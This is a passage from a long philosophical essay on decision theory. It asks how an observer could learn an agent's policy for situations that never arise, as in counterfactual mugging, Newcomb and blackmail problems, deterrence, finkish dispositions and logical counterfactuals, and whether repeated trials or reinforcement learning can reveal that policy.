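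Even an observer who learned that a person would refuse blackmail could not be sure why. Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit, and so would also rarely receive blackmail letters. He thinks someone designing an agent for a world like ours should change what the agent cares about rather than its decision rule.

Not every letter from a predictor hides a policy in this way. In the termite problem, which Soares and Levinstein (2017) also analyse in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the letter goes only to payers with sound houses and refusers with termites. If half of 1,000 owners are payers and a tenth of each group has termites, 450 payers and 50 refusers receive it. Observers therefore see both policies, although 90% of recipients pay when only half of all owners would. They also find that every recipient who pays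 has a sound house and every recipient who refuses has termites. This correlation comes from how the sender chooses recipients, and an observer who did not know that might think that payment kept termites away.

### Threats that work

Deterrence is a familiar real example of a policy that prevents the situation that would reveal it. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka considers a defender who can prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate, even though retaliating would do great harm and no good. He argues that it can be right to form this intention even when it would be wrong to carry it out. In his later *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he says that such intentions may prevent serious offences "without actually harming anyone". If the threat works, there is no attack, and nobody finds out whether the defender would have retaliated.

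David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains* sets out three responses to the paradox. Anthony Kenny and others conclude that forming the intention to retaliate is wrong, while David Gauthier concludes that carrying it out is right. Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Gauthier's position is the closest to the updateless one because he holds that the value of the whole plan justifies retaliating.

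If deterrence succeeds, an observer cannot tell which of these views the defender holds. The defender might be prepared to retaliate, or it might be bluffing. It might also sincerely intend to retaliate but change its mind after an attack, when the threat had failed. Anyone who shares Kavka's view has a moral reason to change their mind then, so even perfect knowledge of the defender's present intentions might not reveal what it would do if attacked.

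The potential attacker may not know whether the defender would retaliate either. *Gauthier on Deterrence* describes a nation that announces a conditional intention to retaliate in order to raise its rival's estimate of the probability of retaliation. If that estimate is r, and the rival would gain g from an unanswered attack but lose l if the defender retaliated, it attacks only if (1 − r)g > rl, or r < g/(g + l). If the loss would be nine times the gain, an estimate of 10% is enough to deter it. When no attack comes, an observer can infer that the rival put the chance at 10% or more, or that it never wanted to attack, but not whether its estimate was right.

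If a rival can detect an updateless defender's actual policy, the defender has a reason to follow through on its threat to retaliate. If the rival responds only to the announcement, the best policy is to threaten retaliation but not carry it out. Two updateless defenders could therefore make the same threat and both avoid attack while having opposite policies, because they disagree about how well their rivals can detect those policies.

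### Beliefs that nobody tests

In game theory, the path of play is the sequence of situations that players reach, and all other situations are off the path. What players would do off the path can determine the path, as when a threat deters an attack. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' entire strategies, including the parts they never carry out.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a weaker condition in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and these beliefs have to be correct only along the path of play. The players can repeat such an equilibrium indefinitely without observing anything that contradicts their beliefs, even if some are false.

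*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a game in which a peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth one unit to him, or plant it and grow four units. If he plants, a dictator decides whether to take all four or only one. Suppose the dictator would take one, but the peasant believes she would take everything. He eats the seed, though planting would have left him with three units. By the next year he has seen nothing to change his mind, and an outsider who watched the same events would not know how much the dictator would have taken.

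Fudenberg and Levine call false beliefs "superstitions", and they distinguish those that lead people to try something from those that stop them trying. If a dictator wrongly believes that a permanent high tax will raise more revenue and introduces it, the peasants stop planting and her revenue falls to zero, so she has a chance to learn from the mistake. A peasant whose false belief stops him from ever planting doesn't get that chance, because he never sees what would happen if he planted.

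The predictor's record can reveal only one kind of mistake. If she wrongly expects an agent to take both boxes, she leaves the large box empty and never discovers that the agent would have left the $1,000 if the box had been full. If she wrongly fills the large box, the mistake is visible because the agent takes both boxes. Of her ten mistakes in the population of 1,000 agents, only the five at full boxes can be discovered. A predictor who left every large box empty would have no visible mistakes. The calculations above assumed that she is equally reliable for both kinds of agent, but a clean record would not establish this.

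Economists have tried to establish when false beliefs about how others would act in situations that never arise make no difference to what happens. In 1993, Fudenberg and Levine claimed that a self-confirming equilibrium always has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, provided it meets a condition they called consistency and some restrictions on beliefs. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample, which shows that even specialists can misjudge how much people's untested beliefs affect their visible behaviour.

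Knowing what the other players want can partly make up for not seeing their responses. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine develop a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use information about their opponents' payoffs to form beliefs about off-path play. A peasant who knew that the dictator preferred a small tax could work out that planting was safe. This method can fail with an updateless agent. Suppose an observer knows that a blackmail victim would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, and assumes that people choose the better outcome in whatever situation they face. The observer will predict that the victim pays, but an updateless victim with the same preferences refuses.

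### Prediction errors as accidental experiments

A predictor's mistakes can put agents in situations that their policies would normally prevent. In the earlier example, the five agents that take both boxes face a full box only because the predictor misjudged them, and they are the only direct evidence that anyone in the population has this policy. A more reliable predictor leaves less of this evidence. At 99.99% reliability, an observer would need 10,000 such agents to expect to see one facing a full box.

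A blackmailer's mistakes are especially informative. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a functional decision theorist who receives a blackmail letter because of a forecasting error should still refuse to pay, even knowing the forecast was wrong. An observer would see someone lose $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000. No updating agent that cared only about money would do that, so a single case would be strong evidence against the ordinary explanation of the agent's behaviour, though pride could still explain the refusal.

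These accidental experiments are useful only to the extent that their sample is representative. If the predictor's errors are random, the five agents are typical of the 500 who would take both boxes. But a predictor may err mostly with people who are hard to read, perhaps because they are undecided, and these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

Accidental departures from a policy can also fail to show what a better policy would achieve. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries seek foreign investment, and an international agency has both offer the investor a monopoly. Each unit of investment produces total welfare of 3 under monopoly and 4 under competition. In one period out of ten, one government refuses to grant the monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other country. The agency's economists find that refusing yields 0 while offering a monopoly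 yields 3.3 on average, so they recommend monopolies. If both countries insisted on competition, the investor would stay in both and each would get 4. The economists never observe this because they only have data on one country refusing at a time.

Someone who wants to know about off-path behaviour can experiment deliberately. Fudenberg and Levine find that patient players experiment often enough to correct false beliefs about play one step off the path, but that false beliefs about play further off it can persist. The predictor could fill one large box in ten at random, whatever she expected the agent to do. About 55 of the 500 agents that would take both boxes would then see a full one, compared with 5 before. Agents would have no new reason to change their responses, because leaving the $1,000 would still be by far the better policy. However, the predictor would give away a million dollars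 for nearly every extra observation.

### Whether rare cases should count

Schwarz thinks that someone who receives the demand for $1 should obviously pay. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a functional decision theorist could receive the letter. He also stipulates that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing cannot deter anyone. He answers the argument that people who refuse seldom receive such letters by saying that this person has already received one.

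A reader of Schwarz's post objected in 2019 that his argument judges functional decision theory by cases its followers hardly ever meet. A functional decision theorist cannot receive the letter if the predictor is perfect, and rarely receives it if the predictor is fallible, and even then the theory's followers come out ahead overall. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish functional decision theorists often do better on average across a population, but denied that this was the right test. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and he thinks selfish causal decision theorists generally win on that test. He admitted that he could not prove his test was the better one.

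In the transparent Newcomb population, whether agents that take both boxes do better depends on which agents are compared. Among agents that see a full box, those that take both get $1,000 more than the others, but across all 1,000 agents, those that take both do far worse on average. Schwarz compares agents that face the same boxes, while his critic compares everyone who entered the room.

Rarity is a weaker defence of refusing than it appears. Letters seldom reach refusers because refusers would refuse, so anyone who cites that rarity is relying on how refusers would respond to a letter and cannot also dismiss that response as irrelevant. They have to defend the refusal itself, including the loss it brings to the unlucky person who holds the letter. But Schwarz's test has a weakness too, since it treats the letter as equally likely to reach anyone. He accepts that an engineer designing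 an agent should consider which problems the agent's dispositions would bring about, but denies that this determines what the agent should do once it faces one. Records of who received letters and what they lost could not settle that disagreement, because both sides accept the same figures.

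## Is there a fact about what the agent would have done?

When the coin lands heads in counterfactual mugging, Omega must determine whether the agent would have paid on tails, even though it never asked the agent to pay. *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that Omega is always right. A prize is evidence about the agent's policy only if there is a fact about what the agent would have done, so an observer needs to know what would make Omega's answer right.

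The agent may have a disposition to pay, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Or the agent may follow a procedure that returns "pay" for the input "tails", whether or not the agent ever receives that input.

### Dispositions that vanish when tested

Philosophers used to assume, as David Lewis puts it in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response on undergoing the stimulus. On this view, a fragile glass would break if something struck it, and an agent disposed to pay would hand over the money if Omega asked. An observer who could discover the agent's disposition by examining the agent would then know what the agent would have done.

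Lewis credits C. B. Martin's 1994 paper with refuting this analysis. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that makes a dead wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the analysis counts the untouched wire as live, but it is dead. The machine can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The untouched wire is then live, although no current would flow if a conductor touched it. A disposition is finkish if testing for it would make it disappear.

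An agent's willingness to pay could be finkish too. Suppose the agent has resolved to pay, but if Omega asked it to, it would reflect that the coin has already landed and change its mind. On heads, Omega never asks, so the resolve remains. An observer who examined the agent would find it set to pay and expect it to receive the prize. But the prize depends on what the agent would do if asked, and this agent would refuse, so an accurate Omega gives it nothing.

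Someone might object that changing one's mind takes time, so the resolve would still be there when the request arrived and should take effect. Lewis answers that responses also take time. A circuit breaker lets a little current through but cuts it off before it electrocutes anyone. An agent could likewise agree to pay, take out its wallet and then stop.

The opposite case may be more common. Nesov's agent, which learns of the deal only after the toss, may have no prior resolution about such offers, and Omega's explanation might persuade it to pay. One participant in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* recommended working out decisions on the spot instead of committing in advance. Such an agent would pay even though an observer who searched it for a commitment to pay would find none.

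The cause of the change can also lie outside the agent. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a protective spell if anything strikes it. Lewis says the glass is just as fragile as others that are physically identical to it, even though it would not break. Similarly, two agents could be exactly alike inside, but one has a friend who would talk it out of paying, so only the other would pay. A predictor who studied only the agents themselves would predict the same choice for both and be wrong about one.

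Lewis repairs the analysis by asking what would happen if the thing kept the internal property that underlies its disposition for long enough to respond. The agent that changes its mind is then disposed to pay, because it would pay if its resolve survived the request. It is also disposed to refuse, because something else in it would destroy that resolve. Lewis accepts that a thing can have opposite dispositions at once. Handfield and Bird take a stricter view in *Dispositions, rules, and finks*, arguing that a person was not disposed to follow a rule if whatever interferes is a fairly permanent part of that person. By that standard, an agent that always changes its mind when asked was never disposed to pay.

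On both views the agent would refuse, and that is all Omega needs to know. Omega also needs to know only what the agent would do when something blocks a disposition without removing it, as an antidote blocks a poison. *Lewis’ Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) objects that Lewis's repair does not handle these cases. An agent that is willing to pay but would faint at the sight of Omega may stay disposed to pay throughout, even though it would not hand over any money.

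Knowing the agent's state on heads is not enough for an observer to determine how it would have responded to tails. The observer also needs to know how the request would have changed that state, and who or what else would have intervened.

### Running the procedure

If the agent is a deterministic program, the changes it would go through are steps in a calculation. In the LessWrong post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor holds that there is a fact about what a program outputs for a given history of observations, provided that it halts. An agent that resolves to pay and then reconsiders is no exception. Its resolve appears early in the run, its doubts appear later, and it outputs a refusal.

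What the agent would have done is definite only if its input is fully specified, including its memories and Omega's exact words as well as the coin landing tails. If the agent would pay a polite Omega and refuse a rude one, whether it would have paid on tails depends on how Omega would have asked. Nesov's coin is deterministic, so it could have landed differently only if something earlier had been different, and that might have changed the agent's memories. Lewis describes a common convention of keeping everything up to the supposed event as it actually was. Under that convention, the agent would hear the request with the memories it actually had when the coin landed.

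The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) where the missing detail changes the result. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, while Right is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulated agent took Right. She left a note saying that it did. One reader asked whether the simulated agent had seen a bomb in Left. Consider an agent that takes Left if it is empty and Right if Left has a bomb. If the predictor simulates it seeing no bomb, it takes Left and she leaves the box empty. If she simulates it seeing a bomb, it takes Right and she puts the bomb in Left. Both simulations are accurate, since each shows what the same policy does in a different situation.

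The input also has to include any randomness the agent uses. MacDermott and colleagues represent an agent that chooses at random as one that observes a random source and then decides by a fixed rule. Suppose the agent pays if a random digit is even, and it looks up the digit only when Omega asks. If the digit comes from a stored list, Omega can read it even on heads. But if the digit would come from a truly random event, that event never happens on heads. There may then be no fact about whether the agent would have paid, only a 50% chance that it would have, and Omega could not learn more than that even if it knew the program completely.

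The run must also end, because a program that deliberates forever neither pays nor refuses. No method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but a deadline solves the problem in practice. If Omega gives the agent an hour and treats silence as refusal, a predictor only has to work out what the program would do in that hour.

Even a run that meets all these conditions shows only one entry in the policy. A program that pays Omega on tails might still take both boxes when it sees a full one. If an agent has ten possible situations, a predictor needs ten runs, or a proof about the program that covers several situations at once. Whether anyone could carry out such runs is a separate, practical question.

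A program can also have a definite response to a situation that its own policy prevents. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an infallible predictor never shows a full box to an agent that would take both, but the agent's program would still return "both" if given a full box as input. That response is a fact about an input that the game could never supply. It is harder to express as a fact about what the agent would do on meeting a full box, because that supposes an infallible predictor has made a mistake. The researcher Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, suggests that a decision problem should specify a way of putting agents into it, which he notes can fail for some agents.

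A predictor who only needs to be right most of the time can rely on statistical patterns alone. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Nesov's Omega needs to know more because it never errs, even about people who don't fit such patterns.

### Which algorithm is the agent running?

MacAskill's main worry about procedures is that the physical facts may not determine which one a system is following. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there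 is no deeper fact about which description is correct.

Functional decision theory faces a serious difficulty because its advice can depend on how we interpret a physical process. In Newcomb's problem, the theory recommends taking one box if the predictor ran the agent's algorithm. But on another reading of the predictor's symbols, she ran a different algorithm, and the agent should take both boxes. MacAskill considers the reply that a system runs an algorithm if its physical states correspond to the steps of the calculation. He objects that such correspondences are too easy to find. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to suppose that if it chose differently, the economy would be different too.

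Working out how the agent would respond to a particular input is a smaller problem. If someone enters 2 + 3 on the foreign calculator, it displays "–5". People who disagree about whether this means five or minus five can still agree on what will appear on the screen. Similarly, they can agree that the agent would hand over $100 at Omega's request without agreeing on what to call its algorithm.

If Omega uses a model of the agent, it still has to interpret the model's output, since a model does not hand over money. The model might print 1 or 0, and Omega has to know which means "pay". Omega can find out by running models of agents it has actually asked. If the models print 1 for the 20 agents who paid and 0 for the 20 who refused, it is reasonable to read 1 as "pay".

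One of MacAskill's readers made a similar point in defence of functional decision theory. The two calculators are isomorphic, meaning you can translate every output of either calculator into an output of the other, so it doesn't matter whether they run "the same" algorithm. If the agent outputs "one-box" and its simulation outputs "une boîte", the agent should choose the pair of outputs that leads to the better result. The agent and the simulation also differ in weight and power consumption, but those differences don't affect the prediction.

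This reply works well for the calculators but not for the economy example, where someone could invent a translation after the fact. A useful translation has to work for cases that nobody used in constructing it. This requirement is sensible for an observer making forecasts, but it does not determine exactly which processes a functional decision theorist should treat as depending on their choice. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must not let the agent's choice affect the economy in this way, and he called the problem one of the main obstacles.

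Demski also argued that other questions require facts about which computations are taking place. He thinks, for instance, that whether an organism is suffering depends on what it computes. Anyone who shares that view already needs an answer to MacAskill's question, but someone who explains the mind differently does not. Demski's other reply was that some indeterminacy should not shock Bayesians, because they already accept that a decision problem does not determine a single correct set of probabilities. He admitted that more indeterminacy is worse.

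### Kripke's argument about rules

Saul Kripke raised a related doubt in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. As Verheggen describes his example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has to work out 68 + 57. She is sure the answer is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit either meaning, but if she meant "quus", her answer should be 5.

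An agent's past payments are open to the same doubt. Suppose it has accepted many deals like Omega's, none of which cost more than $100. Its record fits the rule of paying whenever the deal was worth accepting in advance, but it also fits a rule that is identical up to $100 and requires refusal above that. Any finite record leaves many policies open in this way, but Kripke's sceptic goes further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that nothing in a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means. If that is right, even a being that knew everything about the agent could not discover which rule it was following, because there would be no fact about which rule it was.

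Omega can make its prediction even if the sceptic is right, because it only has to know whether the agent would pay, not whether paying would be correct by the agent's own rule. The sceptic denies that anything about the woman's past makes 125 the correct answer by her own rule, but he doesn't deny that she would answer 125.

However, two standard objections to explaining rules by dispositions do apply to policies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them as the finitude problem and the problem of systematic errors. The finitude problem is that some numbers are too long for anyone to add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, a person would need a brain the size of the universe to deal with them, and it is doubtful that there is a suitable truth about what she would answer. A policy likewise has entries for observations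 that the agent could never take in, and there may be no fact about what the agent would do in those cases. Omega's request is short enough to avoid this problem.

Systematic errors make it harder to say which decision theory an agent follows. Suppose an agent pays Omega when the prize is written in figures but refuses when it is written in words. It might be an updateless agent that misreads words, or it might be following a peculiar rule without any mistakes, and its responses would be the same either way. C. B. Martin and John Heil tried to defend the dispositional account by appealing to finks, arguing that a person can be disposed to add correctly even if something interferes. Handfield and Bird wrote their paper in reply to such attempts. If they are right, we can't say that an agent is really updateless when a permanent feature of its own always makes it refuse.

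Some descriptions of an agent are still better than others. If an observer read the agent's program and saw that it compares whole policies using its original beliefs, "updateless" would be an apt description. A sceptic could offer other descriptions that fit equally well, but they would be more complicated and would not improve any forecast.

### How could a deterministic agent have acted otherwise?

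An observer can find out what the program outputs for an input it never received by running it on that input. But this doesn't show what would have happened if the program had given a different output for an input it did receive. Taylor illustrates this problem with a robot that learns its own source code, A, and then takes action X. The robot believes it could have taken action Y. But A returns X for those observations, so a world in which A returns Y contains a contradiction. Philosophers and computer scientists who reason about such worlds call them logical counterfactuals.

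Schwarz explains why it is so hard to reason about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, but only to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. So if a program that in fact takes one box had taken two, it would follow that the closed box was empty, that it held a million dollars, and that it held a round square. MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, and arrives at one with no atoms or electrons. An agent can't choose between actions by comparing worlds like these.

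Taylor proposes two ways of avoiding logical counterfactuals. One, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the actions it took and the observations it made. Before acting, the agent does not know what it will do, so it can consider statements of the form "if I take this action, that will follow". After acting, it knows which action it took, and every such statement about the other actions becomes trivially true.

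This approach can go wrong if the agent becomes certain of its action too early. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and somehow becomes certain that it will take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, something terrible will happen" then counts as true, because its first part is false. The agent therefore takes the $5, and its certainty turns out to be justified. Another drawback, according to Taylor, is that an outsider with more computing power may already know what the agent will do. The outsider and the agent then consider different things possible, which makes it hard for one to judge the other's choice. She also notes that the decision theory best suited to this approach is inconsistent over time in counterfactual mugging.

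Her other proposal, which she came to prefer, is that the robot's source code depends on its whole policy. If the robot had taken action Y on being told that its code was A, its code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would have seen B instead of A. This removes the contradiction, because no program has to give an output that it does not give. The drawback is that what the agent sees now can depend on what it would do later or in other situations. The past would also have to be different, because the programmers must have written B. Schwarz independently suggests something similar when he asks why the agent should not suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain action, since agents of that kind could exist.

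Demski objected that a world with different source code might differ from ours in many other ways. An agent might have learned from long experience that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. When it considers worlds in which its program turns right anyway, some of those worlds might be unusually rich, and the agent could then turn right because it would like to be the lucky agent that lives there. Taylor replied that it would be even stranger to suppose that a perfect maximiser, with its program unchanged, had picked the worse option. After their exchange, Demski found her approach more plausible but still expected it to run into the problem he had raised.

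One can keep other differences to a minimum by imagining a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* describes agents that imagine their own "innards" being different while the probabilities of everything the innards don't affect stay the same. The programmers then need not have had different intentions. But a predictor might treat a program with a hard-coded exception differently from one that reached the same action by reasoning, so the answer can depend on which program is substituted for A.

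### What this changes for an observer

Suppose the coin lands heads and Omega pays out. The question of what the agent would have done on tails is about the same program with a different input, so it involves no contradiction. It can have an answer even if Taylor's nonrealism is right, because nonrealism denies that there are facts about the results of actions the agent did not take.

A more sweeping nonrealist would deny that there is an answer for tails as well. In counterfactual mugging, as Demski described this position, there would be a fact about how Omega calculates what the agent would have done, but no correct way to calculate it. If two honest Omegas used different methods and disagreed about an agent, neither would be mistaken. A prize would then be evidence only of the result of Omega's calculation, not of the agent's response to tails. This position is hard to defend for a deterministic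 program with a completely specified input, because anyone who runs the program can check a method against the result. It is easier to defend for a person, whose complete input nobody has specified.

Logical counterfactuals become relevant if the coin lands tails, the agent pays, and the observer wants to know why. To state an updateless agent's reason for paying, the observer has to suppose that the agent refuses, although its program pays. On Taylor's preferred view, the observer is imagining a different program, and perhaps different programmers. The observer can still compare what payers and refusers receive from Omega, as the earlier sections did, without working out which program this agent would have had.

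Schwarz also asks whether, when we imagine a theory giving a different output for one problem, we can keep its output for a second problem as it was. The disagreement about whether an agent's responses are linked in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma was over a question of this kind. An observer with the agent's program can learn the policy without settling this question by running the program once for heads and once for tails. But an observer who has seen only the response to heads needs a view on how the two responses are connected.

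## Can repeated trials replace the missing branches?

An observer who wants to see what an agent does on both heads and tails could ask Omega to toss the coin again. Scientists do much the same when they need two responses from one object but can get only one at a time.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, such as a person or a plot of land, as Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), where Yₜ(u) is the unit's response to t and Y꜀(u) is its response to an alternative c. Nobody can observe this difference, because a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend the same year on the standard one. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A policy raises the same problem, with situations in place of treatments.

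People deal with this problem every day by making assumptions. To find out what a light switch does, they flick it and watch the lamp. Holland identifies two assumptions behind this test. Temporal stability means the response does not depend on when the trial takes place, and causal transience means earlier trials do not change later responses. Holland says careful work can make these assumptions plausible but never certain, and someone whose light has been flickering on its own has reason to doubt them.

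The alternative is to assign many agents at random to the two conditions and compare the averages. This gives reliable facts about a population, but not about any one agent's policy. Suppose half of a large group hears an offer like Omega's with a $10,000 prize, and 60% of them pay. The other half hears the same offer with a $50 prize, and 40% of them pay. The share of people in the whole group who would pay only for the larger prize could be anything from 20% to 60%.

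### How many trials are enough?

If an agent's policy is deterministic and never changes, a single tails trial shows whether it pays. Further trials are useful if the agent sometimes acts differently, because it chooses at random or makes mistakes. Let r be its chance of refusing in any one trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance that it pays in all 60 of 60 tails trials is then

(1 − r)⁶⁰,

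which is 5% when r is about 0.049. An observer who sees 60 payments and no refusals can therefore say with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is below about 5%. To get the bound down to 1%, the observer would need about 300 tails trials, or 600 tosses of a fair coin.

An experiment needs many more trials if the agent's policy prevents the situation of interest. With a 99% reliable predictor, an agent that would take both boxes needs about 6,000 rounds to see 60 full boxes. A blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09% would need about 67,000 opportunities to send 60 letters to someone who refuses to pay, and that person would lose $60 million in the process.

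Independence between trials is also a strong assumption. If an agent decided what to do before the first trial and hasn't reconsidered since, its 60 actions all come from one decision.

### When the deal recurs

Nesov's agent knows it will never meet Omega again, whereas an agent in a series of trials may expect to. LessWrong's reference entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would agree to pay if Omega often made such offers. It adds that causal decision theory seems to recommend paying in that case, because paying improves the agent's chance of getting $10,000 in the next round.

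Suppose Omega goes by the agent's record and awards the prize on heads if the agent paid the last time the coin landed tails. Paying costs $100 now. If the probability of another round is q, paying is worth an expected 5,000q dollars in that round alone, so even an agent that cares only about what its payment will cause should pay if q is above 2%. Sixty payments in such a series are good evidence that the agent will pay again, but little evidence of what it would do if Omega came only once.

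Telling the agent which round is the last doesn't necessarily help distinguish an updateless agent from an updating one, because the result depends more on how Omega makes its forecasts than on the number of rounds. If Omega relies on the agent's past choices, a payment in the last round earns nothing in any branch, so both kinds of agent refuse. The last round separates them only if Omega can foresee a departure from those past choices. If Omega instead forecasts each round separately by examining the agent's program, no payment affects a later forecast, and an updating agent that understands this refuses from the start.

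### An opponent who keeps count

An ordinary person who plays often enough can take over Omega's role. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game they consider equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs give him a reason to state what he believes.

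Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will take any hidden card to be high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she hides every card, Bob states 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides the low card, although showing it would save her 25 cents.

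Demski and Garrabrant have Alice play once, against a Bob who is good at reasoning about her. Over many rounds, a Bob with no such talent could learn her policy by turning over each hidden card afterwards and keeping count. If Alice hides all her high cards and shows a fraction s of her low ones, then 1/(2 − s) of the hidden cards are high. Once Bob's estimate settles at that figure, Alice loses

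1 / (2(2 − s))

dollars per round on average. This is 25 cents if she never shows a low card, 33 cents if she shows half of them, and 50 cents if she shows them all.

An observer who never sees the hidden cards can also learn the policy. If Alice goes 60 rounds without showing a card, and the observer knows that half the deck is low, the observer can be 95% confident that s is below about 10%.

Many rounds reveal Alice's whole policy because both situations keep coming up, but they don't reveal her reasons for it. While Bob is still counting, each low card she shows raises his later estimates when she hides a card. So an updating Alice who expects to play for a long time also has a reason to hide her low cards.

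### Keeping the trials apart

An experimenter who wants many trials of Nesov's problem has to make each one resemble a single encounter. The most thorough method is to erase the agent's memory after every trial, so that it can't learn or form a habit. This is feasible for a program that can restart from a saved state, but not for a person. Omega has to forget as well, or an agent that suspects it of keeping records will pay to earn later prizes. An agent that knows about the erasures might also care about what happens to its later selves, who won't remember the current trial, a consideration Nesov's agent did not have.

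The experimenter could let the agent remember the trials but withhold the results until the end. In counterfactual mugging this is only partly possible, since the request for money tells the agent that the coin landed tails. People also change their choices without any feedback. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which subjects faced the same decision problems repeatedly and never learned any results. By the end, 57.5% of subjects made choices that fitted a consistent ranking of the options, and 40% made choices that fitted expected utility theory. Both figures were nearly double those at the beginning, and subjects were also deciding faster. Withholding feedback therefore does not guarantee Holland's stability.

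Anonymity prevents the agent from building a reputation, because Omega can't connect one trial with another. It works only if Omega examines the agent anew in each trial, since Omega needs some information about the agent to make a forecast. The agent still knows its own history, and one that likes to think of itself as a payer may keep paying for that reason.

Experimenters often record every choice, then select one trial at random at the end and pay out only on that one, so winnings from early trials can't influence later ones. However, the random selection adds another gamble, and people may respond to it. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), about half of the subjects preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds when there was no randomisation, but only 25 to 29% did when there was. Random payment also weakens the incentives, since a $100 payment in one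 of 60 trials costs the agent only $1.67 on average. The motive to earn later prizes remains, because random payment scales down costs and prizes alike.

### What an agent learns from its rewards

Repeated trials can teach an agent that initially pays to refuse. Suppose the agent tracks the average result that follows each of its actions and gradually comes to favour the action with the better average. After Omega's request, paying always loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The prizes arrive on heads, when the agent has done nothing, so it doesn't credit them to paying and gradually learns to refuse. If it pays with probability s, and Omega awards the prize on heads with the same probability, its average income is $4,950s per round. As s falls, this income shrinks towards zero, even though the agent's average result after Omega's requests improves.

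Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, makes a general version of this argument about reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. Many standard methods assign a value to each situation:

V(sₜ) = E[r(sₜ)] + γ · E[V(sₜ₊₁)].

Here r is the reward in situation sₜ, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The formula includes present and future rewards but nothing from the past or from another branch. Casper concludes that an agent acting on such values will take both boxes if it ever sees a full one.

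*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a related result by Bell and colleagues from 2021. They showed that in problems like Newcomb's, learners of this kind can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may fail to settle on the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that knew it was following the policy would see no benefit in departing from it. Leaving the $1,000 is not ratifiable, because an agent that knew it was following that policy would expect the other box to be full and would see a benefit in taking the $1,000 as well.

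Casper suggests that a learning method would produce updateless behaviour if it credited each action with all the reward in an episode, including reward that came earlier. This would not be enough in counterfactual mugging, where the payment and the prize never occur in the same episode, so every episode in which the agent pays still totals −$100 and every episode in which it refuses totals zero. Training would have to compare whole policies. If programmers ran a payer and a refuser for 1,000 rounds each and kept the richer one, they would keep the payer, with about $4.95 million.

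The agent doesn't correct its mistake by experimenting, either. Demski and Garrabrant discuss learners that occasionally take an unusual action to see what happens. They imagine such a learner applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can judge its character perfectly. A random theft might go unpunished because nobody could foresee it, but the interviewer would reject a learner that was settled in its willingness to steal. Similarly, suppose an agent normally pays Omega but refuses one request in a hundred at random. Each refusal saves the agent $100, and if Omega can't foresee the refusals, the agent loses no prizes. It may then conclude that it should always refuse.

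An observer who sees an agent's payments decline over a long series of trials has therefore found out how the agent learns, since only the earliest trials show the policy it started with.

### Varying the forgone prize

In most of these trials Omega repeats the same offer. An observer can learn much more by changing the prize, since its size matters to an updateless agent but not to an updating one. With a perfect predictor and a fair coin, paying $100 is the better policy if the prize is more than $100.

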